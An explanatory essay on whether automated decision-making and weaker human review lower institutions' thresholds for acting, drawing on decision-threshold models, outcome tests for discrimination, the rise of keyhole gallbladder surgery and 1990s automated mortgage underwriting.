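# Does removing human review lower the standard for institutional decisions?

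## What is a decision threshold, and what does human review do to it?

Some institutions decide large numbers of similar cases. Lenders decide whether to make a loan, benefit agencies whether a claimant owes money back, health insurers whether to pay for a treatment, and patent offices whether an invention deserves a patent. For a long time a person had to read each file, so staff time and attention limited how many cases an institution could decide, a limit called the human judgment bottleneck. Mortgage lenders began to lift it with software in the 1990s, and language models now lift it for work that consists of reading and writing. According to Lovén's *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), "competent-looking judgment" now costs almost nothing to produce, while the cost of checking it has fallen more slowly.

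Without the cap that human review imposes, an institution can get through its old caseload faster. It can also act on cases it used to leave alone, some of them for good reason. Either change could increase the number of decisions, so that increase, though the most visible sign, doesn't show whether automation leads institutions to act on weaker cases. Answering that question takes other evidence.

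### The threshold and its two parts

A decision threshold is how strong a case must be before an institution acts on it. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the idea with eye pressure and glaucoma. Pressure tends to be higher in diseased eyes, but the two groups overlap. In the paper's stylised figures, pressure ranges from 0 to 40 in normal eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones. A clinic that treats everyone at 30 or above will treat some healthy people (false positives) and miss some sick ones (false negatives).

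Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In another illustrative example from Swets and colleagues, radiologists order follow-up whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5%. They catch 80 of every 100 cancers but also send 20 of every 100 healthy women for follow-up. At a cutoff of 2%, they catch 95 cancers and send 50 healthy women. A better test shrinks the overlap between the results of women with and without cancer, so a clinic can catch more cancers without sending more healthy women for follow-up. Because accuracy and the cutoff can change independently, Swets and colleagues measure them separately.

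Many institutions apply two cutoffs in sequence. The selection threshold is how promising or suspicious a case must look before the institution examines it. The evidence threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the institution approves, refuses, accuses or otherwise acts. Doctors use a similar pair. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* defines the testing threshold as the point at which a doctor has no preference between ruling the disease out and ordering a test, and the treatment threshold as the point at which a doctor has no preference between ordering a test and starting treatment.

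De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020), in *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, estimated both thresholds by giving general practitioners in Switzerland and the United States written cases with known probabilities of disease. The doctors began investigating appendicitis at a probability of 52% and treating it at 69%. For streptococcal sore throat, they began investigating at 16% and treating at 88%. Few of the doctors could have stated these numbers; only 29% of their estimates for appendicitis, and 39% for sore throat, fell in the right range. But their thresholds could be inferred from their decisions. Outsiders often have to infer an institution's threshold in the same way, because a lender or a welfare office may never have written it down.

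Automation can lower the threshold for investigating people without lowering the threshold for accusing them. A tax office that screens every return by software might investigate more people on weaker suspicion, but still require bank records before it sends a bill. A low threshold for investigation can be detected from how often investigations find nothing. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* uses insurance claims to estimate doctors' thresholds for ordering chest CT scans, reasoning that a doctor whose scans keep coming back negative is probably testing low-risk patients.

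A marginal case is one the institution acts on under the new process but would not have acted on under the old one. An adverse decision, such as a debt notice or a denied claim, takes something from a person or refuses them something.

### What a reviewer supplies

A human reviewer provides capacity, information and the power to refuse, and an institution can lose any one of these and keep the others.

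Capacity is the number of cases that the institution can decide. An agency with staff for 20,000 investigations a year should investigate the 20,000 most suspicious cases. Its selection threshold then results from its staffing, not from a deliberate choice. If the agency doubles its capacity, the next 20,000 cases will be less suspicious than the first, unless it also gets better at ranking cases.

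Reviewers can add information that isn't on the form, as when a loan officer phones an employer or a caseworker notices that two income records belong to different people. How much they learn this way varies widely. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a high-cost British lender whose examiners made on-the-spot decisions from standard credit data after limited contact with the applicant, so automating those decisions would have lost little private information. They estimated that a machine-learning rule would have earned the lender about 61% more per applicant on borderline decisions, because the examiners ranked those applicants badly.

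The power to refuse is the ability to review a recommended decision and stop it. Software that drafts decisions for a clerk to approve removes most of the limit on how many decisions can be made, while the clerk formally keeps the power to refuse. The clerk can still contribute information only if there is time to open the file.

California has written part of this distinction into law. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that a decision involves a human only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) put the rules into effect from 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to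 comply with the part on automated decisions. The conditions for human involvement don't limit how many files one reviewer may clear in an hour, and a reviewer with a minute per file has little chance to consider other information or use the authority to change a decision. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), cites evidence that organisations implement "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently.

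### A thousand loan applicants

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants. It sorts them by predicted risk into 600 strong applicants, who default (fail to repay) 5% of the time, 200 middling ones, who default 15% of the time, and 200 weak ones, who default 30% of the time. The lender approves anyone whose predicted risk is 10% or less, so it makes 600 loans, of which 30 default. It now wants to make 800 loans.

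It could loosen the cutoff to 20% and keep the same predictions. The 200 middling applicants come in, and 30 of them default.

Or the lender could keep the cutoff at 10% and improve its predictions. Suppose new data on applicants' bank accounts split each of the refused groups in half. Among the middling applicants, 100 have a 6% risk of default and 100 have a 24% risk. Among the weak ones, 100 have a 6% risk and 100 have a 54% risk. The same 90 people in these two groups would default as before, but the lender has a better idea of who they are. Two hundred more applicants now qualify under the same cutoff, and 12 of them default.

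| Process | Loans | Defaults | Average default rate | Default rate of the 200 marginal cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 10% cutoff | 600 | 30 | 5% | none yet |
| Looser cutoff (20%), same predictions | 800 | 60 | 7.5% | 15% |
| Same cutoff (10%), better predictions | 800 | 42 | 5.25% | 6% |

Approvals rise by a third either way, so we can't tell from the volume of lending which change the lender made. The example also leaves out the rejections that better predictions would normally cause, because the lender would find that some of the original 600 were worse risks than they looked and turn them away.

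The average default rate is also misleading. Under better predictions it rises from 5% to 5.25%, although the lender has relaxed nothing, because the newcomers are a little riskier than the typical borrower but still well within the lender's cutoff. A change in the mix of applicants can also hide a real loosening. Suppose the lender loosens its cutoff to 20% just as an advertising campaign replaces its 600 strong applicants with even stronger ones, who default only 2% of the time. Then 12 strong borrowers and 30 middling newcomers default, for a total of 42 out of 800, or 5.25%, the same as under better predictions. The two lenders differ only in the newcomers' own default rate, which is 15% with the looser cutoff and 6% with better predictions.

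### Judging by the marginal cases

Following the example, we can test whether the standard fell by comparing the outcomes of the marginal cases with the old cutoff. If the cutoff was a 10% risk of default and newly approved borrowers default at 15%, the standard fell. A rate of 6% is consistent with better sorting but doesn't quite prove it, because an average can hide borrowers above the cutoff. A hundred new borrowers at 1% and a hundred at 11% also average 6%, and the second hundred should not have been approved. A rate above the cutoff is therefore stronger evidence of a lower standard than a rate below it is of better sorting.

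Researchers on discrimination have faced the same difficulty when asking whether a lender or a police force holds two groups of people to different standards; here the comparison is between an old process and a new one. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine officers who search any driver at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband. White drivers in the example are either 1% or 75% likely to carry it, and black drivers either 1% or 50%. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50%, which looks as though the police search black drivers on weaker suspicion, even though the threshold is the same for both groups. The success rates differ because they are averages that depend heavily on cases far from the threshold, which is what "infra-marginality" refers to.

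The error can even reverse the answer. In another of their constructed examples, officers search 71% of one group and 64% of the other, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Those rates are equally consistent with either group facing the lower threshold. When Simoiu and colleagues estimated the thresholds directly for 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that success rates were misleading in practice too. The same problem arises in lending. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) shows a single 50% cutoff producing repayment rates of 71% in one group and 64% in another. Hull's *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* formalises the remedy of comparing only people who are right at the decision-maker's threshold.

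Those people are hard to identify because doing so requires knowing what a different process would have decided in the same case. The lender in Dobbie and colleagues' study assigned first-time applicants to examiners by blind rotation, so the examiners received similar applications on average. Some examiners were more lenient than others. If a lenient examiner approves, say, 70 in 100 applications and a strict one 60, any difference in results between the two groups comes from the extra ten. An institution could make the same comparison by running its old and new processes side by side on randomly assigned cases, though few have a reason to.

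Even then, whether one group appears to face a stricter standard depends on the outcome one measures. Marginal immigrant applicants earned the British lender £570 more in long-run profit than marginal native-born applicants, nearly four times as much, so by that measure the examiners held immigrants to a stricter standard. The researchers found no such bias when they measured short-run default, which the lender used to judge its examiners.

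Often there is no outcome to measure. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the usual examples of this "selective labels" problem: a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how a candidate performs only after hiring. The problem is worse when an institution becomes stricter. A lender that loosens its cutoff can see whether its marginal borrowers repay, but a health insurer that refuses more claims can't see whether treatments that never took place would have helped. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that evaluating an algorithm against a human is even harder when the human saw things that the data do not record. A loan officer who met two applicants with identical files may have had a sound reason to approve one and refuse the other,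 so whether the approved applicant repaid is weak evidence of whether the refused one would have.

For adverse decisions, the available evidence is often the reversal rate, the share of re-examined decisions that a reviewer overturns. This rate depends heavily on which decisions are re-examined. If an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, ten patients appeal, and eight win, the reversal rate is 80%. Even if all ten appeal rulings are correct, the share of wrong refusals among the 1,000 could be anything from 0.8% to 99.8%, because the other 990 patients may have had weak claims or may have been too ill or too busy to appeal. A fall in the reversal rate after automation is just as hard to interpret, because the people who appeal may have changed along with the decisions.

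### Who a lower bar hurts

How high a threshold should be depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts treating malaria, which doctors may do on a modest suspicion because delay can kill, with giving chemotherapy, for which they want near certainty. Making decisions cheaper changes part of that calculation for the institution, but it doesn't always lower the threshold.

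The kind of decision matters just as much. When the invented lender loosens its cutoff to 20%, 170 of its 200 marginal borrowers repay loans they would otherwise not have received. The lender loses money on the other 30, who may end up with ruined credit or without the house. A lower threshold for accusations, like the one Australia's Robodebt scheme applied to welfare recipients, mainly affects people who did nothing wrong, because the innocent greatly outnumber the guilty in most populations. If a benefit agency has 100,000 claimants, 1,000 of them cheating, and the same error rates as in the breast-cancer example, it catches 800 cheats and accuses 19,800 honest claimants with the stricter cutoff. With the looser one, it catches 950 cheats and accuses 49,500 honest claimants, which is 150 more cheats caught and 29,700 more honest people accused.

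## Why might cheaper decisions lower the threshold, and why might they not?

A small model shows how the cost of acting affects how strong a case needs to be. Suppose an institution must decide whether to act on a case, by approving a loan, say, or sending a debt notice. If the action is warranted, the institution gains b. If it isn't, the institution loses L. Processing the action costs k either way, and leaving the case alone costs nothing. If p is the probability that the action is warranted, acting is worth pb − (1 − p)L − k on average, and the institution should act when that sum is at least zero. Solving for p gives the threshold:

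p* = (L + k) / (b + L)

If b = 100, L = 300 and k = 60, the threshold is 360/400, so the institution should act only when it is at least 90% sure. If software cuts k to zero, the threshold falls to 300/400, or 75%. Acting on a case with an 80% chance of being warranted would then gain the institution 20 on average, instead of losing it 40.

The institution is weighing the same gains and losses as before, so the lower threshold doesn't mean it has become careless. Cases that weren't worth the paperwork now are. But even with no paperwork, the threshold can't fall below 75%, because when k is zero the formula becomes L/(b + L), which depends only on the good a right action does and the harm a wrong one does. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives doctors' thresholds from a similar comparison, using the benefits and risks of a treatment and the reliability and risks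 of the test done beforehand.

Economists have used falling costs of this kind to explain why more Americans went bankrupt. Livshits, MacGee and Tertilt (2010), in *Accounting for the Rise in Consumer Bankruptcies*, simulated households over their lifetimes and found that lower transaction costs of lending, together with a lower cost of going bankrupt, could largely account for the rise, while greater uncertainty about income and expenses could not. *The Democratization of Credit and the Rise in Consumer Bankruptcies* (Livshits, MacGee and Tertilt, 2016) models lenders that pay a fixed cost to develop each new type of loan contract. When that cost falls, lenders introduce contracts for riskier borrowers. They do the same when they get better information about who will default, so we can't tell which change occurred just from seeing riskier borrowers get loans.

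### A full caseload works like a cost

Many institutions are limited less by the cost of processing another file than by a shortage of staff to read it. This shortage has the same effect on the threshold. Suppose processing is free, b and L are as before, and an agency has 1,000 cases whose probabilities are spread evenly between 75% and 100%. All of them are worth acting on, but the agency has staff for only 400. If it picks the strongest 400, its threshold is 90%.

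At that point, the capacity to handle one more case would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300, or 60, to the agency. Economists call this value a shadow price. It equals the processing cost in the first example, so it produces the same threshold. If software removes the cap, the threshold drops to 75%.

The first 400 cases include 20 wrong actions. The next 600 include 105, because the average probability that an action is right is only 82.5% in those cases. The agency's mistakes rise from 20 to 125 and its error rate from 5% to 12.5%, but its total net gain also rises, from 32,000 to 50,000. If b and L count everyone's gains and losses, the extra actions do more good than harm and the old threshold only rationed staff time, though the 105 people harmed by the new mistakes may disagree.

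A shortage of money can restrain an institution in the same way as a shortage of staff. In *A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards*, Fishman, Parker and Straub (2020) add a cost to their model for each loan that takes up room on a bank's balance sheet, and find that the bank screens applicants more tightly to save its limited capital for the best ones. A lender that automates its underwriting but is still short of capital may therefore not loosen its standards at all. An agency whose staff already had time for every case worth acting on would not loosen its standards either, because a lack of staff time was not limiting its decisions.

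### When the cost is in the review

The result changes if the institution pays for a review before deciding. A caseworker who has spent three hours on a file can't get that time back, whether she accuses the claimant or drops the case. The review cost is the same either way, so it doesn't affect her choice, and the evidence threshold is 75% whether the review cost 60 or nothing. The cost does affect the selection threshold, because it determines which files are worth opening.

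Suppose a review costs 60 and always reveals the truth. Acting gains 100 if action is warranted and loses 300 if it isn't. A review is worthwhile only if there is at least a 60% chance that action is warranted. Above 80%, the expected loss from acting without a review is less than the cost of the review. The agency therefore ignores cases below 60%, reviews those between 60% and 80%, and acts on the rest without review.

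If the cost of a review falls to 6, the agency reviews every case between 6% and 98%. Its selection threshold is much lower, so it opens files on many people who have probably done nothing wrong. But it also makes fewer mistakes, because it now reviews the cases between 80% and 98% that it used to act on without review.

The upper limit in this example is 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the loss from a mistake, and the same formula appears in work on very different subjects. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives it for an AI system that can carry out a decision itself or pay to pass it to someone else. If passing a case on costs a fifth as much as an error, the system should act alone when it is at least 80% sure. If it costs a twentieth as much, the threshold rises to 95%. In Fishman and colleagues' model, banks check applicants only if the share of good borrowers in the pool is below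 1 minus the cost of checking divided by the loss on a bad loan. Cheaper checking can therefore tighten lending standards. If the cost falls from a fifth of the loss to a twentieth, banks start checking applicants in pools with between 80% and 95% good borrowers, whom they previously approved without checks.

*Coarse Screening* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) studies a seller who can investigate buyers before deciding whether to trade and at what price, as a bank does when it buys credit data. The seller investigates only buyers close to the borderline, and this band widens in proportion as information gets cheaper. Within the band the sharp cutoff disappears, so some buyers the seller would have excluded get a chance to trade, and some it would have accepted may be excluded.

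Much therefore depends on whether the software makes it cheaper to look into a case or to act on one. Making files cheaper to read lowers the selection threshold and can improve decisions, while making notices cheaper to send lowers the evidence threshold, at least until it reaches the 75% floor. Many systems do both, and an agency that buys software to read files can soon end up using it to send notices too.

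Cheaper decisions might lead institutions to examine far more cases. A firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions might check all of them. Hill (2026) proposes this as a hypothesis in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, named after a model that its vendor sells for making cheap automated decisions. The hypothesis assumes that institutions have plenty of unmet demand and that other costs don't get in the way. Hill notes that it could fail because someone still has to assemble the evidence, define the criteria and deal with the exceptions. More checks also don't necessarily bring much more evidence. Hill cites a study by Kohli in which the judgements of nine leading language models on the same material carried about as much information as two independent votes.

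Opening a file can also burden the person it concerns, who may have to find old payslips or hire a lawyer. *Optimal Multistage Adjudication* includes this burden in its analysis of when the authorities should take a case to the next stage, along with the risk that people will avoid good behaviour for fear of a proceeding. An agency that counts only its own costs will open too many files once opening them is nearly free.

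### Who pays, and who found the evidence

Now suppose the institution bears only a tenth of the loss from its mistakes, perhaps because it sells its loans to investors or because a wrong debt notice mostly harms the person who receives it. In the institution's own calculation, L is then 30, and with k at zero the threshold is 30/130, or about 23%. The institution would act on a case with a 25% chance of being warranted and expect a net gain of 2.5. When the full loss of 300 is counted, the same action does 200 of net harm on average.

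| Share of the loss the institution bears | Threshold when k = 60 | Threshold when k = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (L = 300) | 90% | 75% |
| A tenth (L = 30) | 69% | 23% |

Removing the processing cost lowers the threshold by 15 percentage points for the institution that pays for its mistakes and by 46 points for the one that doesn't. In the second institution, the expense of employing a clerk had partly made up for the missing liability. On this model, automation poses the greatest risk to standards in institutions that pay for little of the harm they do, and those institutions might look reasonably careful until they automate.

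Removing review can also increase errors without changing the threshold, if the reviewers were gathering evidence. For example, suppose 100 cases all look 80% certain on the application form. A reviewer who makes a phone call about each one finds that 50 are 96% certain and 50 are 64% certain. With a cutoff of 75%, she acts only on the first 50 and makes two mistakes. Software that reads only the form and uses the same cutoff acts on all 100 and makes 20 mistakes.

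An auditor comparing the written rules would find the same 75% threshold in both. The problem shows up only in the 50 marginal cases, of which just 64% are warranted.

A similar gap appears when software overestimates its own accuracy. *Act or Escalate?* proves that a system in effect lowers its threshold by as much as it overestimates its chance of being right. If its rule is to act at 75% and it is ten points overconfident, it actually acts at 65%. An underconfident system leaves too many cases alone. Both errors make outcomes worse, but people subject to adverse decisions will mind overconfidence more.

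An institution might keep its reviewers but lose the benefit of what they know. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models a manager who has formal authority over many kinds of decision but gets worse at each one as she monitors more of them. She does best by concentrating on the decisions where her judgment is most valuable and leaving the rest to the machine, including some that she would have decided better. If valuable occasions for judgment become more common, she monitors fewer kinds of decision and leaves more to the machine. This is a sensible use of her limited time, but it means that her name on a decision is weak evidence that she thought about it.

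### Reasons the standard might hold or rise

The most important consideration against a lower threshold is better prediction, which let the hypothetical lender make more loans under its old cutoff. Agrawal and colleagues start with a choice between a safe action and a risky one that turns out well half the time. Suppose the safe action is to leave the case alone and, using the numbers from above, the risky one gains 100 or loses 300. A decision-maker who can't tell the good cases from the bad should never take the risk. If software correctly identifies 60% of the good cases and 60% of the bad ones, she can act on the good ones it identifies and be right every time. She then acts in 30 of every 100 cases instead of none, with the same threshold as before.

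Their predictions can also be unreliable. With these numbers, acting on favourable predictions is worthwhile if they are right more than 75% of the time, the same floor as before. An institution can often get more favourable predictions from a system by accepting that more of them will be wrong. Agrawal and colleagues show that when the hidden downsides of acting are large enough, having people who are good at spotting them makes it sensible to choose the looser system, because those people will catch some of its errors. Their paper doesn't discuss what happens if an institution tunes its software with good reviewers in place and later lets them go to save money. The institution is then left with a system that was only safe when somebody was checking it.

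In the same model, the kind of human judgment worth keeping depends on how good the predictions are. When predictions are poor and the default is to do nothing, a person adds most by noticing a hidden opportunity and pushing for action. Good predictions lead the software to recommend action often, so it becomes more useful for a person to notice hidden costs and stop the action.

In some settings, better prediction leads to fewer actions. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who orders an invasive examination when she isn't sure about a suspicious scan. A more accurate reading lets her rule out cancer with more confidence, so fewer patients have the examination. Whether an institution acts more or less often with better information depends on what it does when it is unsure. A fraud office that drops doubtful cases will probably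 act more often, while a bank that blocks doubtful card payments will probably block fewer.

However, institutions have to pay for good predictions, and some have little reason to. Building a model to predict who will default is expensive, but applying it to one more borrower costs almost nothing, so the investment pays off best for lenders with many customers. Yannelis and Zhang (2021) tested this on American car loans in *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets*. Where a few lenders dominated the market, delinquency was lower and lenders were more likely to buy extra data on borrowers. Interest rates were also lower there for borrowers with credit scores below 600, although economists normally expect prices to be higher in concentrated markets. These are correlations across counties and years, but they are a reason not to assume that every automated lender screens well, since a small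 lender may use a cheap model if it can't justify the cost of a good one.

Consistency also helps. If one examiner acts when 65% sure and another only when 85% sure, the outcome of a 70% case depends on who reviews it. A single cutoff of 75% removes the first examiner's weakest actions and adds sound ones that the second would have missed. The average threshold stays the same, but there are fewer wrongful actions and fewer missed ones.

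Software also earns no commission, whereas a loan officer whose pay depends on the number of loans has a reason to see a borderline applicant as acceptable. But staff incentives can also discourage approval. The British lender described earlier judged its examiners on short-run default. If it had stopped doing so, they would probably have approved more immigrants, and those extra loans would probably have been profitable.

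Finally, an institution that automates has to write down its cutoff. Most of the Swiss and American doctors described earlier couldn't state their own thresholds, and in an office with 200 examiners, each has their own unwritten one. An auditor can read a cutoff in software, run it on last year's cases and ask why it is 75% and not 80%.

A cutoff written into software is easier to lower than one applied by human examiners. Getting 200 examiners to accept weaker cases takes new instructions and training, and some of them will object or quietly carry on as before. With software, a manager who needs to meet a quarterly target can change one number and apply it to every applicant the next morning, so a mistake affects all of them. A written cutoff therefore protects applicants mainly when someone outside the manager's chain of command sees the changes.

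### Gallbladder surgery as a test

Gallbladder surgery offers a way to check the model in a case that doesn't involve software. In 1989, American surgeons began removing gallbladders through a few small cuts, using a camera, instead of through one long incision. Patients went home sooner and recovered faster. Doctors still decided who needed the operation, but the burden of operating had dropped sharply.

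Escarce (1995) found a 22% rise in gallbladder removals between 1989 and 1993 among patients aged 65 or over in Pennsylvania. In *Indications for and Outcomes of Cholecystectomy*, Shea, Berlin and colleagues (1998) counted 1,611 operations at five community hospitals in 1989 and 2,031 in 1993, a rise of 26%. *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994) reports a 28% rise across the state. *Cholecystectomy in Sweden 2000* reports that rates also rose in Scandinavia and Britain.

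A general rise in surgery doesn't seem to explain the increase in gallbladder operations. *Increased cholecystectomy rate after the introduction of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1993) compares gallbladder surgery with two other operations in one health plan. Between 1988 and 1992, appendix removals, which are rarely optional, went from 0.76 to 0.73 per 1,000 members. Hernia repairs, which are about as discretionary as gallbladder surgery, went from 2.01 to 2.19, which was not a significant change.

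The best evidence of a lower threshold is the change in which patients had surgery. In Pennsylvania, the share of patients with uncomplicated gallstone disease fell until 1989 and then rose rapidly, as did the share whose surgery was planned rather than urgent. Patients' ages and other illnesses stayed the same, which makes it less likely that surgeons were reaching people who had been too frail for the old operation. Escarce concluded that clinical thresholds had fallen. Shea and colleagues, including Escarce, found that nearly all the growth at their five hospitals came from uncomplicated and planned cases.

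Johanning and Gruenberg studied 6,473 gallbladder removals in *The changing face of cholecystectomy* (1998). The total rose 29% over nine years, but operations on patients without gallstones grew much faster, and those for biliary dyskinesia, in which the gallbladder empties poorly, rose by 348%. They called this "indirect evidence" of lower thresholds but did not establish the reasons.

Not every hospital fits the pattern. At one American medical centre, the rate of operations jumped by 50% in 1990, when the technique arrived, and then settled 11% above its old level. The severity of patients' disease didn't change, and the surgeons there concluded that their reasons for operating hadn't either. The jump could have come from a backlog of patients who had put off the old operation and came forward for the gentler one. But a backlog runs out, and in Pennsylvania the rate was still well above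 its old level four years later. The statewide records also cover far more surgeons, so they are stronger evidence for a lower threshold, though they don't show that every surgeon lowered theirs.

Family doctors and patients were also making decisions about surgery. *The Trend of Cholecystectomies After the Introduction of Laparoscopic Surgery* cites several explanations that Lam and colleagues offered for the rise in Scotland, including more referrals from family doctors and fewer patients refusing surgery. A patient who wouldn't accept a long scar to relieve occasional pain might accept a few small ones. In that case, the patient's threshold for surgery fell, while the surgeon's may have stayed the same.

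In *Cholecystectomy also on rise in Alberta*, Hilsden and Shaffer were more worried about surgeons using the operation for diagnosis. They asked whether surgeons should remove the gallbladder to find out if it was causing a patient's unexplained pain. When an operation is easy to perform, it can replace the investigation that used to come before it. An agency would be doing much the same if it sent a debt notice to see whether the recipient disputed it.

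A lower threshold is not necessarily a mistake. If a safer operation cuts the model's loss from unnecessary surgery from 300 to 200, the right threshold drops from 75% to 67%, even with processing costs at zero. A surgeon who kept the old threshold would deny some patients an operation worth having. In Maryland, the odds of dying were 78% lower with keyhole surgery than with the open operation, after adjustment for differences between patients. The death rate across all gallbladder operations fell from 0.84% in 1989 to 0.56% in 1992.

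But so many more people had the operation that the total number of deaths didn't fall significantly. At the five community hospitals, infections and heart and lung complications became less common, while major injuries during surgery, such as cuts to the bile duct, became more common. Whether the extra operations were worth it depends on how much pain and later illness they prevented, and Escarce left that question to further analysis.

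The surgeons' case for a lower threshold depends on a fall in L that patients themselves experienced. Automating paperwork usually reduces only k. In the model, that can justify lowering the threshold from 90% to 75%, but no lower, because a wrong debt notice harms the recipient as much when software sends it as when a clerk does.

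## Did automated underwriting loosen mortgage lending?

American mortgage lenders began handing decisions to software in the mid-1990s, and in the same years they began to lend people more relative to their incomes. This timing doesn't establish that the software loosened lending, because the rules for judging applicants were changing too, and a lender could in principle adopt either change without the other. Comparing two rival software systems makes it possible to separate the effects, because at first only one of them changed the rules.

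### Underwriting by hand

Underwriting a mortgage means checking the applicant's documents, judging the risk of default and deciding whether to lend. In the early 1990s, a trained employee usually did this by working through the file with a set of guidelines. The most influential guidelines came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Lenders tended to follow these guidelines even for loans they didn't plan to sell to the two companies.

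One important guideline concerned the debt-to-income ratio, a borrower's monthly debt payments divided by monthly income before tax. The usual limit was 36%, so a household earning $5,000 a month could spend up to $1,800 on its mortgage and other debts. Underwriters could allow a higher ratio for an applicant with other strengths. Freddie Mac gave lenders an example in which a good credit score justified a ratio of 41%.

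This system came under strain whenever homeowners rushed to refinance, because lenders suddenly needed many more underwriters. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that the large lender Countrywide began building its own software in 1991 after a "serious shortage of qualified underwriters". The developers built it to copy the decisions of expert underwriters. They wanted each employee to handle more loans and had no plans to change the lending standard.

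Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter went through trials in 1994 and became generally available in 1995. For most applications, Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution". A loan marked "caution" could still qualify, but only after an underwriter reviewed it by hand.

Desktop Underwriter at first applied Fannie Mae's existing manual rules, but Freddie Mac had analysed which loans went bad and built the results into Loan Prospector. Debt-to-income ratios were only weakly related to default, so Loan Prospector gave them less weight. A 1996 newspaper report put the highest ratio it accepted at 72%, or $3,600 a month for the household above. Initially, approvals at such high ratios went to people with offsetting strengths, such as good credit, a large deposit or substantial savings.

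Freddie Mac had published its rules for manual underwriting, but it kept Loan Prospector's algorithm secret, so even the lenders using the software couldn't inspect its cutoffs. Most of what outsiders know about the new standard comes from what lenders told the trade press.

### Separating the software from the rules

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan used press releases to find the lenders already using each system when it went on general release. They found nine for Loan Prospector and about twice as many for Desktop Underwriter. Both groups automated at the same time, so if lending changed more at the Loan Prospector lenders, the new rules are the likely reason.

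The comparison would be misleading if lenders that already wanted to take more risk had chosen Loan Prospector. Lenders seem to have chosen it because they already did more business with Freddie Mac. Before the systems existed, future Loan Prospector users sold Freddie Mac about half of the loans they sold to the two companies, while future Desktop Underwriter users sold it about a quarter. No other characteristic the researchers examined clearly predicted the choice.

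After adoption, the share of loans above 2.5 times the borrower's annual income rose by about 18% at the Loan Prospector lenders, relative to the Desktop Underwriter lenders. The researchers chose 2.5 because a household with fairly heavy other debts would reach the old 36% limit at about that point. These loans had made up about 15% of the market, so the rise was about three percentage points. Middle- and high-income borrowers, as well as poorer ones, took out larger loans relative to their incomes.

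Loan records that include debt-to-income ratios show a similar pattern, though they don't identify the lender. In counties where the early Loan Prospector users had a market share 3.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the share of loans above the 36% limit rose more, with the difference peaking at just over one percentage point. Only 7.5% of loans had exceeded the limit in 1993. At first the increase came from borrowers who put down at least 20% of the price.

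The same difference in market share also raised a county's house prices by about 0.8% by 1996 and by 1.85% at the peak, or 1.4% when Johnson and Tzur-Ilan accounted for the county's total exposure to early users of either system. Prices in the more exposed counties hadn't been growing unusually fast before 1994, and they grew more slowly than elsewhere after 2000, as other lenders adopted similar rules. That slowdown is evidence against the idea that the Loan Prospector lenders were just more aggressive, since aggressive lenders should have pushed up prices in the later boom too.

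Early use of Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter had no statistically significant effect on house prices while the system applied the old underwriting rules. The effect was larger after Fannie Mae added statistical rules similar to Freddie Mac's. By 1999 the two companies were buying loans with very similar debt-to-income ratios.

This is good evidence that lending doesn't loosen simply because software applies the rules. It's weaker evidence on whether cheap decisions loosen lending, because the early systems didn't make decisions very cheap. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in late 1995, and a representative of one early user said, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective." Lenders with either system finished home-purchase applications only about two days faster than similar lenders without one. In the previous section's model, the processing cost k had barely changed, so lenders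 had little reason to change the threshold. The loan-size comparison is also between two groups of software users, so it can't detect any change that automation caused in both.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimated that the spread of the two systems could explain between 44% and 77% of the nationwide rise in American house prices from 1993 to 2002. They reached the 44% figure by assuming no further effect on prices after the first two years.

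These national figures deserve less weight than the county results because they depend on the assumptions that later adopters behaved like the nine early ones and that a difference between counties would also appear as a rise across the whole country. If everyone can borrow more but lenders have no more money to lend, interest rates rise and offset some of the effect. The researchers argue that the supply of money did grow in these years, but they call their national estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Some of the price growth may also have come from buyers who saw prices rising and expected the rise to continue. When the researchers added that behaviour to a simple model, the model roughly reproduced how prices kept diverging for years after the first lenders switched.

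### Larger loans and riskier loans

Loan Prospector clearly relaxed the rule on debt-to-income ratios, but it may not have lowered the decision threshold, because that ratio is only one predictor of default. Suppose a lender accepts risks of up to 10%. An applicant with a ratio of 50%, a large deposit and a spotless credit record might have a 6% risk, while one with a ratio of 34% and neither strength might have a 14% risk. Under the old limit, the lender rejects the safer applicant and accepts the riskier one. Weighing all the factors together reverses both decisions, so borrowers end up with more debt without being more likely to default.

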